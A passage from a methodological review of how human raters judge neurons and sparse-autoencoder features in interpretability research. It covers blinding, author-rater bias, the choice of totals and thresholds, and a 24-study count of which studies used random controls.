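Recruiting outside raters removes only the first kind of influence. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the same outside raters scored SAE features that the authors had chosen for their effect up to 29 points higher on average than random ones. The authors had a good reason to study influential features, and they reported both averages. Readers given only the higher average would have thought the typical feature scored much better than it did.

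### One blinded author

Bricken and colleagues first studied a few features in detail, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew. They called these features "cherry-picked" and then used a random sample to find out how interpretable the rest were.

One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, did all the human scoring. He had written the 14-point rubric with another author, Nick Turner. Jermyn was blinded, presumably to whether each unit was a feature or a neuron. For each unit, he formed one interpretation from its whole range of activations, then scored separate intervals of that range against it. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or about two and a half per unit.

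The median feature interval scored 12 points. The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about it.

The comparison hardly depends on the threshold, because any cut-off from 1 to 11 points would put the typical feature interval above it and the typical neuron below it. The interpretability rate is much less certain, because a median of 12 implies only that at least half of the feature intervals scored above 8 points, the authors' informal standard.

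Jermyn also did not find a meaning in every neuron. He scored at least half of them 0, so his false-alarm rate was probably no higher than 50%, by the same reasoning as in the AlexNet study. It is hard to say more without random examples.

With only one rater, we can't tell how much the scores depended on his personal standard. Such standards can differ a lot even between co-authors, as they did in the softmax linear unit study. Blinding also couldn't remove the authors' influence on the rubric, which gives higher scores for specific interpretations and sensible effects on the model's output. Both criteria are reasonable, but another team might have given them less weight.

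### Two authors rating together

The raters for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* were two of its authors. They studied SAEs for attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each SAE, the two worked together to inspect 30 random live features and decide whether each had a clear explanation.

| Model | SAEs | Share of live features with a clear explanation |
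|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12, one per layer | 60% to 97%, average 80% |
| Gemma 2B | 1 | 66% |
| GELU-2L, a two-layer model | 1 | 83% |

The authors calculated a 95% interval for each SAE. The interval for the lowest rate, 60%, is 41% to 77%. Pooling all 360 features from GPT-2 Small narrows the interval to about 76% to 84%. These intervals account only for chance in which features were sampled, and would be just as narrow if the raters had made the same mistake about every feature.

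The two authors said they had used a relatively strict standard but expected errors in both directions. They might have been overconfident about features that respond to several things, and might have missed abstract features whose meaning is hard to spot on the screen.

Raters may overlook some interpretable features, which could affect the comparison between layers. About 89% of features were rated interpretable in the first four layers of GPT-2 Small and 75% in the other eight. The authors found mostly simple features in the early layers, such as ones for single tokens, and more complex concepts in the middle layers. The later features may be less interpretable or just harder to recognise.

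When two people rate together, one can point out a sentence that the other has overlooked, but readers can't tell from a joint verdict how often the two would have disagreed. In the BERT study, the two raters gave different answers for 38% of the random sets. If they had talked, the one who saw a pattern might have persuaded the other.

### Different thresholds for the same verdicts

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, rated features from an SAE and a transcoder to find out whether the transcoder's were as interpretable. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

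The authors took 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia 410M and shuffled them. They judged each feature from its top-activating examples without seeing which type it was, and looked up the types only after judging all 100. They rated 41 transcoder features interpretable, 8 maybe interpretable and 1 uninterpretable. For the SAE, the counts were 38, 8 and 4.

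The authors also noted which interpretable features were "context-free", meaning that they seemed to respond to a single token wherever it appeared. There were 6 of these among the transcoder features and 16 among the SAE features. The same verdicts therefore give quite different rates under different definitions of a yes:

| What counts as a yes | Transcoder | SAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable or maybe | 98% | 92% | 6 points |
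| Interpretable | 82% | 76% | 6 points |
| Interpretable and not context-free | 70% | 44% | 26 points |

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the two types were about equally interpretable. That fits the middle row, where the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −10 to 22 points. In the bottom row, the interval runs from 7 to 45 points in favour of the transcoder. SAEs also find single-token features in networks with random weights, so someone who wants to know what training added might prefer the stricter definition.

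However, a motivated author might also choose the bottom row after seeing the results, because having three definitions makes it easier to find one that favours a particular method. Authors can avoid this by fixing the definition before they unblind the data and by publishing the counts in every category, as Dunefsky and colleagues did.

The same paper describes another way for authors to guard against their own expectations. In nine case studies, the authors traced a random transcoder feature's connections to features in earlier layers and formed a hypothesis about what it responded to before reading any of the texts that activated it. For one feature, the connections pointed to surnames, years and semicolons, so the authors guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. The top examples confirmed the guess, but they could have proved it wrong. Examples are less likely to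 contradict a description that a rater wrote after reading them.

### Which units count in the total

Two teams can agree about every feature and still report different rates of interpretable features if they divide by different totals. Bricken and colleagues set aside dead and very rare features, which made up 11% of their total. They had the impression that almost none of the very rare features were interpretable, so leaving them out raises the rate. They believed the very rare features were a by-product of how the SAE had learned and did not reflect anything real in the language model.

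The excluded share can be much larger. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom the authors had invited to comment, trained a similar SAE on another one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. None of his features were dead, but more than half belonged to a group that activated very rarely, and he could not work out what the features in this group had in common.

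Suppose that an SAE has 10,000 features. All the numbers in this table are assumptions:

| Group of features | Number | Raters would say yes to |
|---|---|---|
| Never active | 1,000 | 0 |
| Very rare | 4,000 | 200 (5%) |
| Common | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) |

The rate is 80% if only common features count, 47% if every feature that is ever active counts, and 42% if all 10,000 do.

The total should include every feature if the question is how much of the SAE makes sense, but it should give more weight to features that are active more often if the question is whether a feature active on a typical piece of text will have a meaning. If each common feature is active on one token in 10,000 and each very rare one on one in a million, the very rare features account for less than 1% of all activity. Weighting by activity then gives a rate of about 79%, close to the rate for common features alone.

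The choice of total can also change which method looks better. Suppose a second SAE of the same size has 8,000 common features, of which raters would accept 70%, and 2,000 dead ones. Its rate among common features is 10 points lower than the first SAE's, but it has 5,600 interpretable features compared with the first's 4,200. Reporting the number of features in each group would let readers see both differences.

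Whether a feature counts as live depends on how much text the researchers use. The two authors who rated attention features counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 100,000 inputs. If an input means a token, a feature active on one token in 500,000 would have only an 18% chance of counting as live, although Bricken and colleagues would have kept it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports the share of live features in its SAEs as a separate measure of quality. Based on a batch of only 512 tokens, that share was between 12% and 45%.

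### Experimenter expectancy

Nobody has measured how much a personal stake affects ratings of neural network units, but psychologists have studied the effects of researchers' hopes for decades. Much of this work began with Robert Rosenthal, whose early experiments included one with supposedly gifted rats. In *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, Rosenthal and Rubin (1978) summarised 345 experiments on whether people tend to get the behaviour they expect from others, in eight areas ranging from animal learning to inkblot tests. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research*, report that the average effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.33, or a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

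Critics disputed these results from the start. In 1968, Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver argued that the experiments had serious flaws, and most replications by Barber and others found no significant effect. According to Holtz (2021), in *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*, Rosenthal replied that a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other, so he combined the studies and argued that an effect remained. Holtz adds that it was probably smaller than in the first experiments.

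A textbook chapter, *The experimenter as a source of bias*, is harsher. It points out that the early studies had few students and that their results are not robust by today's standards. It counts the effect among psychology's "zombie" findings, but still recommends accounting for experimenter effects when designing a study.

The correlation of 0.33 does not carry over to author raters, because in most of these experiments the researcher's expectations changed how a person or animal behaved, and a rater's hopes don't change a neuron's activations. Expectancy matters more when authors recruit outside raters. An author who explains the task in person may show enthusiasm for certain answers, and a rater who wants to help may pick up on it. Outside raters are better protected from this if they get the same written instructions for every method and never meet the authors.

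Harris and Rosenthal also note that the creators or supporters of a new technique usually study it first, and sceptics do so later. Interpretability research seems to follow this pattern. The field is also small, so people who did not work on a paper may still have a stake in its general approach. Nanda, for example, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues as an outsider and later co-authored the attention and transcoder studies.

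### Researcher allegiance

Researcher allegiance, the belief that a particular treatment is better than its rivals, is a closer parallel to an author's belief in a new method. Most of the evidence on allegiance comes from trials of psychotherapy. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) report an early estimate by Lester Luborsky and colleagues that allegiance explained 69% of the variance in the results of studies that compared therapies.

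Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, or about 7% of the variance. The size of the correlation also depended on whether the reviewers believed in allegiance bias, so research on this bias may be biased in the same way.

Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, compared trials with and without an author who had an allegiance to the therapy, using 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large when an author had such an allegiance (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66). It was 2.39 times as large when an author had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, but this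 estimate comes from only six meta-analyses and is imprecise (interval 1.15 to 4.99). Allegiance showed no clear effect in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (1.07 times as large), which made up most of the sample.

If impartial raters would accept 50% of a new method's features, multiplying the odds of acceptance by 1.31 would raise this to 57%, and multiplying them by 2.39 would raise it to 71%. These figures are only illustrations, because therapists can influence their patients.

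The correlation may also arise because researchers favour a therapy that earlier studies showed to work, and then find again that it works. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, call this the true efficacy hypothesis. An author of an SAE paper could likewise be enthusiastic because the features really are clear.

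Some evidence suggests that true efficacy is not the whole explanation. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes an analysis of 79 treatment comparisons, in which allegiance was more strongly related to the results in lower-quality studies. One possible reason is that enthusiasts put less effort into the treatment they don't favour.

The same could happen when researchers compare ways of finding features. In a separate comparison of accuracy, Dunefsky and colleagues chose a training setting that suited transcoders and, because they had limited computing power, used it for SAEs too. They acknowledged that it might not have been the best setting for SAEs. If a disadvantage like this makes a rival method's features less clear, blind raters will correctly report this, but the comparison will still be unfair.

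Forensic psychology provides a more direct test, because different people can judge the same material. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists all scored the same offenders' files with standard risk scales. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The raters had expertise and a scoring guide, as author raters often do, but their scores still tended to favour their own side.

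Designers of scales for predicting violence and other offending report better results than independent researchers do. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared studies of nine of these scales. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a person who later offended had been rated as risky, divided by the same odds for a person who did not offend. It averaged 6.22 in the designers' own studies and 3.08 in independent ones.

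Earlier reviews disagreed about whether such a difference exists. One review, by researchers who had co-authored two of the scales, found similar accuracy in both groups. Singh and colleagues object that it included no statistical tests. Their own estimate for designers is based on only 12 of 104 samples.

### The case for author raters

The designers' better results may partly reflect skill. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* notes that developers often take part in early studies because they have expertise with the instrument, although their involvement may also inflate the results. Authors who rate units have a similar advantage. Jermyn, for example, had helped to write the rubric, so he did not have to guess what "specific" meant in it.

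Authors also know what the screen should look like. If a bug highlights the token after the one that activated the unit, an author may notice something is wrong, while an outsider may call the unit meaningless or invent a rule that fits the misplaced highlights. The screens can be complicated even without bugs. Those for attention features also showed which earlier tokens contributed to each activation and how much each part of the layer was involved.

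In that study, the researchers used their knowledge to investigate a feature that helps the model predict "board" when a text repeats a word that came before "board" earlier. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases that fit this description but did not activate the feature. They checked every case by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction there, often because the text gave a stronger reason to expect another word. An outsider might have counted these cases as failures of the description. But researchers who want their description to be right also have a reason to explain exceptions away, and readers have to trust that they would have checked supporting cases as thoroughly.

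Authors often rate features themselves partly because nobody else is available to do it. Bricken and colleagues found scoring so laborious that they kept their sample small, and outside raters would have needed training. Ratings by blinded authors are much better than no ratings for an early test of a new idea.

Psychotherapy researchers have found a way to keep this expertise while balancing investigators' stakes in the outcome. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* recommends trials in which each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own side. It also stresses that allegiance is a normal human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not a deliberate attempt to skew results. In an interpretability study comparing two methods, each method's supporters could prepare their own SAE, agree with the other side on the threshold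 and the total in advance, and then rate a shuffled mixture of features.

### Authors and outsiders on the same units

There appears to be no published study in which authors and outsiders gave yes-or-no verdicts on the same units. A few studies come close:

- In the forced-choice task with partly covered photographs, two authors were only slightly more accurate than crowd workers, but this measures skill, not leniency.
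- The two researchers who rated features for *From Input to Output* did not see each other's answers, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87. The study did not compare authors with outsiders.
- The annotators for *C²R* gave answers that matched those of a language model 97.3% of the time. The study compared people with a model, not with its authors.

We therefore don't know whether authors say yes more often than outsiders, or by how much. Finding out would take fairly little work, because the attention study published the screens for 30 random features from each layer of GPT-2 Small. If these are the features its authors rated, an outsider could judge all 360 in about nine hours, at a minute and a half each, and compare the result with the authors' average of 80%. If the outsider and the authors disagreed about a fifth of the features, the comparison would measure the gap between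 their rates to within about five percentage points. Several outsiders would have to repeat the exercise to show whether the gap came from authorship or from one person's standards.

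## How often studies include controls

No one appears to have published a count of how often researchers include a control when people rate single units. Concern about the problem predates most of these studies. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and that this had already led to some illusory progress.

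The closest thing to an audit is *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which codes ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. Two of the ten (Bricken et al. and Dunefsky et al.) include human ratings, but the coding does not cover what the raters saw. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, using as its example two peer-reviewed studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism.

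### A sample of 24 studies

Without an audit, the best available answer is a count from a sample. The one below contains 24 papers and preprints from 2015 to 2026, which meet two conditions:

- people judged single neurons, image-network channels, directions or SAE features, or judged descriptions of them;
- the paper gives a result from those judgements.

Some of the papers came from web searches for human ratings of units, each kind of control, and interpretability illusions. Others came from the references of papers already found. For example, the study of feed-forward neurons described below came from the references in Vijayakumar's survey.

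The two conditions exclude some relevant work. Szegedy and colleagues looked at random directions but collected no ratings. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had people check 110 descriptions, but these described circuit components. The sample also leaves out theses, such as Bocini (2025), which tested ten highly selective neurons with curated sets of control images.

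A control counts only if people judged it. If a language model scored features from a random network but the human raters never saw them, the human ratings had no control.

### Three studies without a control for chance patterns

The earliest study in the sample, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015) by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, compared a network trained to recognise places with one trained to recognise objects. Crowd workers saw the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit, named a common theme, and marked the segments that didn't fit it. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the segments.

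The workers also had to reject three planted images that activated the unit very weakly. This checked that they were paying attention, but not whether they would find a theme in 60 random segments. The high threshold gives some protection against chance themes, since a property that half of all segments have would fit at least 45 of 60 random ones less than once in 10,000 sets. But workers chose the theme after seeing the segments and decided for themselves what fitted it, so the real chance may be higher.

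Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used a much lower threshold. They took 160 random neurons from a language model's feed-forward layers and found the 25 sentence openings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

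Geva and colleagues thought that three matches would be unlikely among random sentences, but this depends on how common the property is. If 5% of texts have it, the chance that at least three of 25 random texts will have it is about 13%, compared with 1.2% for at least three of ten. A reader who would notice any of 50 properties this common should expect to find about six patterns in a random set of 25. More specific patterns are much harder to explain by chance. If one opening in 1,000 ends with a particular word, at least three of 25 random openings will end with it in only about two sets per million. The finding that every neuron had a pattern is therefore weak evidence, but many of the individual patterns may be real.

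Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, adapted this method to BERT. Because many neurons were strongly correlated, they examined principal components, the directions along which activation vectors vary most. For the first five components in each of four settings, they read the sentences with the highest and lowest values in a collection of 6,507. They could describe the sentences at one or both ends for 18 of the 20 components, for example as sentences built around the verb "have".

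A reader has two chances to find a pattern in each component, one at each end. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study, a single rater found a pattern in 33% of random sets. At that rate, a reader would find one in 55% of components, or 11 of 20. For random directions, the rate was 91% per set, which would give a pattern for nearly all 20. So finding patterns in 18 of the 20 components does not show that principal components are more meaningful than random directions.

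However, Nikolaev and Padó's main conclusion was that BERT's upper layers mostly track shallow properties, with little sign of high-level meaning. False alarms threaten this conclusion less than missed patterns do. Nikolaev and Padó also had evidence that didn't depend on their reading, such as a correlation of −0.62 between one component and sentence length.

### The studies and their controls

In the table, "only" marks a comparison with another group that may also contain meaningful units. A dash means that no blinding or control of the relevant kind was found.

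| Study | Unit | Number rated | Raters | Blind to | Control | Right answer? | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolei Zhou and colleagues, 2015 | Image-network units | Units from two networks | Crowd | – | Another network only | No | About 60% of units per layer passed |
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Image-network units | Units with automatic labels | Crowd | – | Human-written labels only | No | 71% of automatic labels accepted in the last convolutional layer |
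| Gale and colleagues, 2020 | Image-network units | 3,299 | Paid volunteers | – | Output units only | No | "Yes" to 21% in hidden layers, 71% in the output layer |
| Borowski and colleagues, 2020 | Feature maps | 45 and 80 | Experts and lay people | – | No reference images | Yes | 92% correct with photographs in the first experiment |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021 | Neurons | 25, plus controls | Six annotators | Real or random set | Random examples, random directions | No | Pattern in 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions, 14% of random sets |
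| Geva and colleagues, 2021 | Neurons | 160 | Graduate students | – | – | No | Pattern in every neuron |
| Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021 | Image-network units | Over 12,000 trials | Crowd, two authors | – | No reference images | Yes | Crowd 66% to 68% correct, against 60% without references |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Neurons | 660 | Three authors | Model | Another model only | No | About 35% against 60% up to 40 layers |
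| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | SAE features, neurons | 162 | One author | Probably unit type | Neurons only | No | Median of 12 points against 0 |
| Nikolaev and Padó, 2023 | Principal components | 20 | Authors | – | – | No | Description for 18 of 20 |
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023 | Image-network units | 756 | Crowd | – | Other networks only | Yes | About 80% correct |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024 | SAE features, neurons | Random units and the 30 most influential per task | Machine learning researchers | – | Neurons only | No | Average of 52.8 against 32.6 for random units |
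| *Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024 | SAE features | 342 | Five and seven raters | SAE type | Another SAE type only | No | Gated 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| *Jumping Ahead*, 2024 | SAE features | 405 | Five raters | SAE type | Other SAE types only | No | Similar ratings for three types |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, 2024 | SAE features | 420 | Two authors | – | – | No | Average of 80% in GPT-2 Small |
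| Dunefsky and colleagues, 2024 | Transcoder and SAE features | 100 | Authors | Unit type | SAE features only | No | 82% against 76% |
| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, 2024 | Descriptions of SAE features | 81 | Human raters | – | – | No | Correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores |
| *Beyond Top Activations*, 2025 | Descriptions of neurons | 200 neurons | Crowd | – | Other methods only | Yes | Best average correlation about 0.2 |
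| Paulo and Belrose, 2026 | SAE features | 105 | Authors | – | – | Yes | 64% correct, against 20% by guessing |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SAE features | 100 | Four people, two AI models | Method | Other methods only | No | Human average of 2.92 against 1.95 and 1.92 |
| *SAEExplainer*, 2026 | Descriptions of SAE features | 50 | Three annotators | Method | Other methods only | Yes | 43.67 of 50 correct, against 31.00 to 40.67 |
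| *C²R*, 2026 | SAE features | 30 | Three annotators | – | – | Yes | 97.3% match with a language model |
| *From Input to Output*, 2026 | SAE features | 40 | Two researchers | Each other's answers | – | No | Agreement on 37 of 40 |
| *Explanations that Transfer*, 2026 | Descriptions of SAE features | 30 passages | Five medical experts | – | – | Yes | 27 of 30 correct |

### What the counts show

| What counts as a control | Studies | Share of the sample |
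|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1 | 4% |
| Random directions | 1 | 4% |
| Random weights | 0 | 0% |
| The same task without reference images | 2 | 8% |
| Any of these | 3 | 13% |
| Any of these, or a comparison with other units, networks or methods | 16 | 67% |

The share of studies with a control depends mainly on whether a comparison group counts as one. If it does, two thirds of the studies had a control. If a control requires raters to judge material with no pattern to find, only the BERT study had one, and it used both random examples and random directions.

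Studies that report an interpretability rate need the stricter definition, because researchers can measure false alarms only with items that contain no pattern. The looser definition is reasonable for studies that only claim one method beats another.

The count of zero for random weights excludes work by Bricken and colleagues, who examined features from a model with shuffled weights but knew which model it was and gave no scores. Heap and colleagues have since called for routine randomised baselines, but raters in the sample's six studies from 2026 saw none.

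Eight of the 24 studies set a task with a right answer, which limits how much imagined patterns can distort the results, even without random examples. The other 16 relied on raters' verdicts or scores, and only one of those 16 studies measured false alarms.

Blinding was more common. Eight studies hid the source of the items, including seven of the 13 that had only a comparison group. Researchers seem to have worried more about favouring one method than about seeing patterns that aren't there.

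The three studies with a stricter control all date from 2020 or 2021, and none of the 17 later studies has one. Part of the reason may be that researchers moved their controls to automated scores. Five studies used a random control for an automated measurement but did not have people rate it:

- Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's directions at random.
- Bricken and colleagues shuffled a model's weights.
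- *Jumping Ahead* and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* used SAEs with random weights.
- *SAEExplainer* used random features in a test of how features change a model's output. A language model received three sets of texts, two of them written while a random feature was amplified, and had to pick the set that matched a description.

In most of these cases, the researchers already had the control material and could have added some of it to the rating sessions with little extra work.

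### Small human checks in 2026

Several recent papers rely mainly on automated scores and add a small study with people. *SAEExplainer* trains a language model to describe SAE features, and rewards descriptions that lead to texts activating the feature. In its human study, three annotators used the descriptions to choose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a similar one that did not activate it.

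The other descriptions came from Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and from Neuronpedia, an online library of features. Neuronpedia supplied its default descriptions and others written by GPT-5 and Claude. Each method's descriptions were tested in 150 choices. SAEExplainer's descriptions led to nine more right answers than Claude's, a difference that could be due to chance.

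Someone who guesses will be right half of the time, but people may do better than that without a description, for example because the activating text is more unusual. In Zimmermann and Borowski's task with partly covered photographs, which also had two options, people were right 60% of the time without reference images. The table shows how many choices the descriptions would account for if people here were also right 60% of the time without them.

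| Source of descriptions | Right answers out of 150 | Choices explained if the baseline is 50% | Choices explained if the baseline is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 131 | 75% | 68% |
| Claude | 122 | 63% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 49% | 37% |
| Activation Oracles | 95 | 27% | 8% |
| Neuronpedia default | 93 | 24% | 5% |

The order of the methods doesn't change, but Neuronpedia's default descriptions go from modestly useful to almost useless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends a baseline without explanations when people predict a model's behaviour. The same idea would work here if people saw the two texts alone or with a description of a different feature.

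The human check in *C²R* had another purpose, to test whether a language model could replace people as a judge. Three annotators each read examples for 30 features, wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Each annotator made 450 predictions, which nearly always matched the language model's. The scores correlated less closely, at 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the annotator.

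This agreement is evidence that people and the model read examples in similar ways. It doesn't show how either would respond to a feature without a meaning, because the check included none.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used no human raters, so the study is not in the sample. It tested SAEs in which each feature's direction has only a few non-zero entries, which saves storage. Two language models judged 25 features from each of three SAEs without being told which SAE each feature came from. For each feature, they received the 15 top-activating snippets, scored their coherence from 1 to 5, and either named a concept or answered "no clear concept".

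| SAE | Average coherence | Features given a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.59 | 100% |
| 200 non-zero entries out of 512 | 3.72 | 96% |
| 7 non-zero entries out of 512 | 2.83 | 84% |

Mendoza-Smith takes the 84% as a sign that even the most compressed SAE finds meaningful features. But the judges named a concept for nearly everything they saw, and the study included no sets of random snippets. If the judges would also name a concept for most random sets, the 84% would be very weak evidence of meaningful features. The coherence scores are more informative because they differed between the most compressed SAE and the others. Adding 25 random sets to the 75 real ones would have made the percentages much easier to interpret.

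### Surveys of human evaluation

Larger surveys have counted how often papers on explainable AI involve people at all. Most of this research is about explaining a model's decisions, such as which parts of an image led to a classification, rather than the meaning of single units.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few selected examples.

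*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. About 11% of the papers included a user study, while 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports the lowest figure. Its database search found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainability. Of these, 253 also contained terms that suggested a study with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included one.

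These figures differ so much partly because they have different denominators. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a new method, whereas the database search included any paper that matched its search terms. Those terms included words for human participants, so the search would probably miss a paper whose authors themselves read the top examples for 30 features and reported how many made sense.

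The surveys measure the share of all papers that include human evaluation, not how often studies include controls. The sample of 24, by definition, contains only studies with human judgements. Multiplying the percentages, for example to conclude that 4% of 11% of papers have a random-examples control, would also be wrong because they describe different kinds of research.

Incomplete reporting could affect any count of this kind. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of human evaluation of long texts written by language models, found that 23% of papers did not report the number of annotators and only about half described the instructions. If interpretability papers are similar, some studies may have used blinding or controls without mentioning them.

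The same survey found that authors served as annotators in 13% of the papers with some information about their annotators. In the sample of 24 studies, authors did all the rating in six (25%) and some of it in a seventh.

### How the selection affects the counts

The 24 studies are not a random sample, so the percentages apply only to them. A confidence interval would not fix this, because calculating one assumes the studies were drawn at random from the field.

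Controls probably look more common in this sample than they are, because memorable papers are overrepresented and a paper can be memorable because of its control. The BERT study is well known for showing that random directions look as meaningful as neurons, and anyone searching for controls will find it quickly. Without it, the count for random examples and random directions would be zero out of 23.

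Small human checks are often in appendices, as in *SAEExplainer* and *C²R*, so a search of titles and abstracts will miss them. If most of them also lack controls, a complete list would have an even lower share of studies with controls.

Searching for the name of the field doesn't solve the problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returns papers about mechanisms in other sciences and misses many relevant papers that never use the term. One large database returned only 24 results for the term.

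The studies are not independent either. Neel Nanda co-wrote five of them, including the one by Elhage and colleagues, and three come from overlapping teams that include Zimmermann. Elhage's and Bricken's teams both worked at Anthropic, and Paulo and Belrose contributed to two. Counting each study once, these four clusters account for 11 of the 24, so the habits of a few groups strongly influence the counts.

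The share of studies with any control also depends on borderline decisions about which studies to include. It would rise from three out of 24 to five out of 26, or 19%, if the sample included Szegedy and colleagues, who looked at random directions, and Colin and colleagues, who took account of different baselines for two image networks.

A better audit would start from a list that doesn't rely on memory, such as every paper that cites Bricken and colleagues in a given year. Two people could read a random sample in full, including the appendices, independently record which controls each paper used, and ask authors about missing details. If 100 of the sampled papers contained human ratings and four of those had a random-examples control, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with human ratings on the full list that had this control would be about 2% to 10%.
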